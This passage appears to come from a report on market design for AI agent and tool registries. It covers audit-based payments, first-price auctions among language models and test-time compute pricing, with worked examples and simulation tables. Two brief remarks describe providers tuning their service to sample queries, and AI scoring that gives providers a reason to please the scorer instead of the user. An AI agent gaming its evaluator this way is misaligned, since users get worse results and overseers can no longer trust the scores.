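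The platform can save money by auditing only some reports and scaling up the payments for those. With a 10% audit rate, it multiplies the payments for audited reports by ten. This keeps the average payment the same, but the variance was 15 to 30 times as high as with full audits, and in more than half of the rounds the platform audited no reports. Small providers might not tolerate that much risk. The audits also have to include agents that were not selected, so a tool registry would have to run tools that no user had called.

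The scheme also requires the platform to know exactly what being selected is worth, which a registry can't easily determine for an email tool whose provider hopes to win a subscriber. When the platform's estimate was off by 5%, the mechanism selected exactly the right agents in only 46.5% of cases. Zhou and colleagues do not address collusion or benefits from outside the platform.

### Bidding for the call

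A registry could also auction each request, but this favours good tools only if the reward depends on results. Suppose a call earns a provider $0.50. A good tool costs $0.20 to run and succeeds 90% of the time, while a weak one costs $0.02 and succeeds 10% of the time. If providers earn the fee whether or not the call succeeds, the weak tool's provider can bid up to $0.48 and the good tool's provider only $0.30. If they earn it only when the call succeeds, the weak tool's provider can bid at most $0.03 and the good tool's provider $0.25.

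*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions with rewards of this kind. AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt, and the highest bidder pays its bid and earns a reward based on the quality of its answer. Agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them so that they keep some profit, and as a result the prompt can go to an agent that values it less. If one agent values a prompt at 100 but bids 60, and another values it at 70 and bids 65, the second wins and the market loses 30 in value.

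Trivedi and colleagues measure the worst such loss by the price of anarchy, which they define as the equilibrium total divided by the best achievable total (the reverse of the ratio for competing creators), so 100% means no loss. The theoretical guarantee for first-price auctions is 63% in general and 86.5% if the bidders' values are independent. Competition raises the general guarantee from 63% to about 82% if the second-highest bidder always values the prompt at half the average top value or more.

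Trivedi and colleagues then simulated auctions among 110 language models, using recorded answers to more than 30,000 prompts.

| How prompts reach a model | Share of the best achievable value |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.2% |
| Always the best single model | 78.1% |
| The best model for each group of similar prompts | 89.4% |
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% |
| Auction, equilibrium chosen to be bad | 98.8% |

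Losses were larger when one strong model had little competition. In a market with one generalist and three weaker niche models, the loss reached 5.1% in the bad equilibrium. Replacing a niche model with a second generalist reduced it to 0.8%.

These figures come from choosing among language models, not tools, and the bidders were simulated. Each bidder had a roughly accurate estimate of its chance of answering correctly, and the simulation scored every answer reliably. Tool providers may know less about their own chances, and someone would have to pay for the scoring, whether it came from users' ratings, automatic tests or an AI judge. Scoring would also give providers a reason to please the scorer instead of the user.

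A high total also doesn't mean users do well. Trivedi and colleagues assume users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so all the gains go to the bidders and the platform.

### Competing on what a provider supplies

Even when users can judge quality, providers may supply the wrong amount of it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that sell access to language models and can make a model compute for longer before it answers. This usually improves the answer, but users pay for the extra computing. In one example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02, and both providers charge 25% above cost.

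| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Value to the user after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 |

Provider 1 wins the user with either setting, so it chooses the high one, which earns it $0.25 instead of $0.06. The user loses $0.54 and the provider gains only $0.19. In simulated markets based on measurements of real models, the best achievable total of user value and provider profit was up to 19% higher than the total in equilibrium. The figure depends on assumptions about profit margins and how much users value accuracy. A tool provider that charges per result could likewise have an incentive to send more data than the user needs.

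Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a quality and a price. The offer with the highest quality minus price wins, and the user pays a price that leaves them as well off as the second-best offer would have. Each provider does best by choosing the setting that creates the most total value and bidding its true cost. In the example, provider 1 would switch to the low setting, and total value would rise from $0.80 to $1.15. Provider 1 would get the whole gain, while the user would get $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 in the ordinary market, because provider 2 is such a weak competitor.

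The auction works only if the platform can verify the quality that providers promise. Providers estimate this quality from a few sample queries from the user, so they might tune their service to the samples and do worse on the real work. For tools, the platform would have to keep checking real results after the auction, which again requires execution records.
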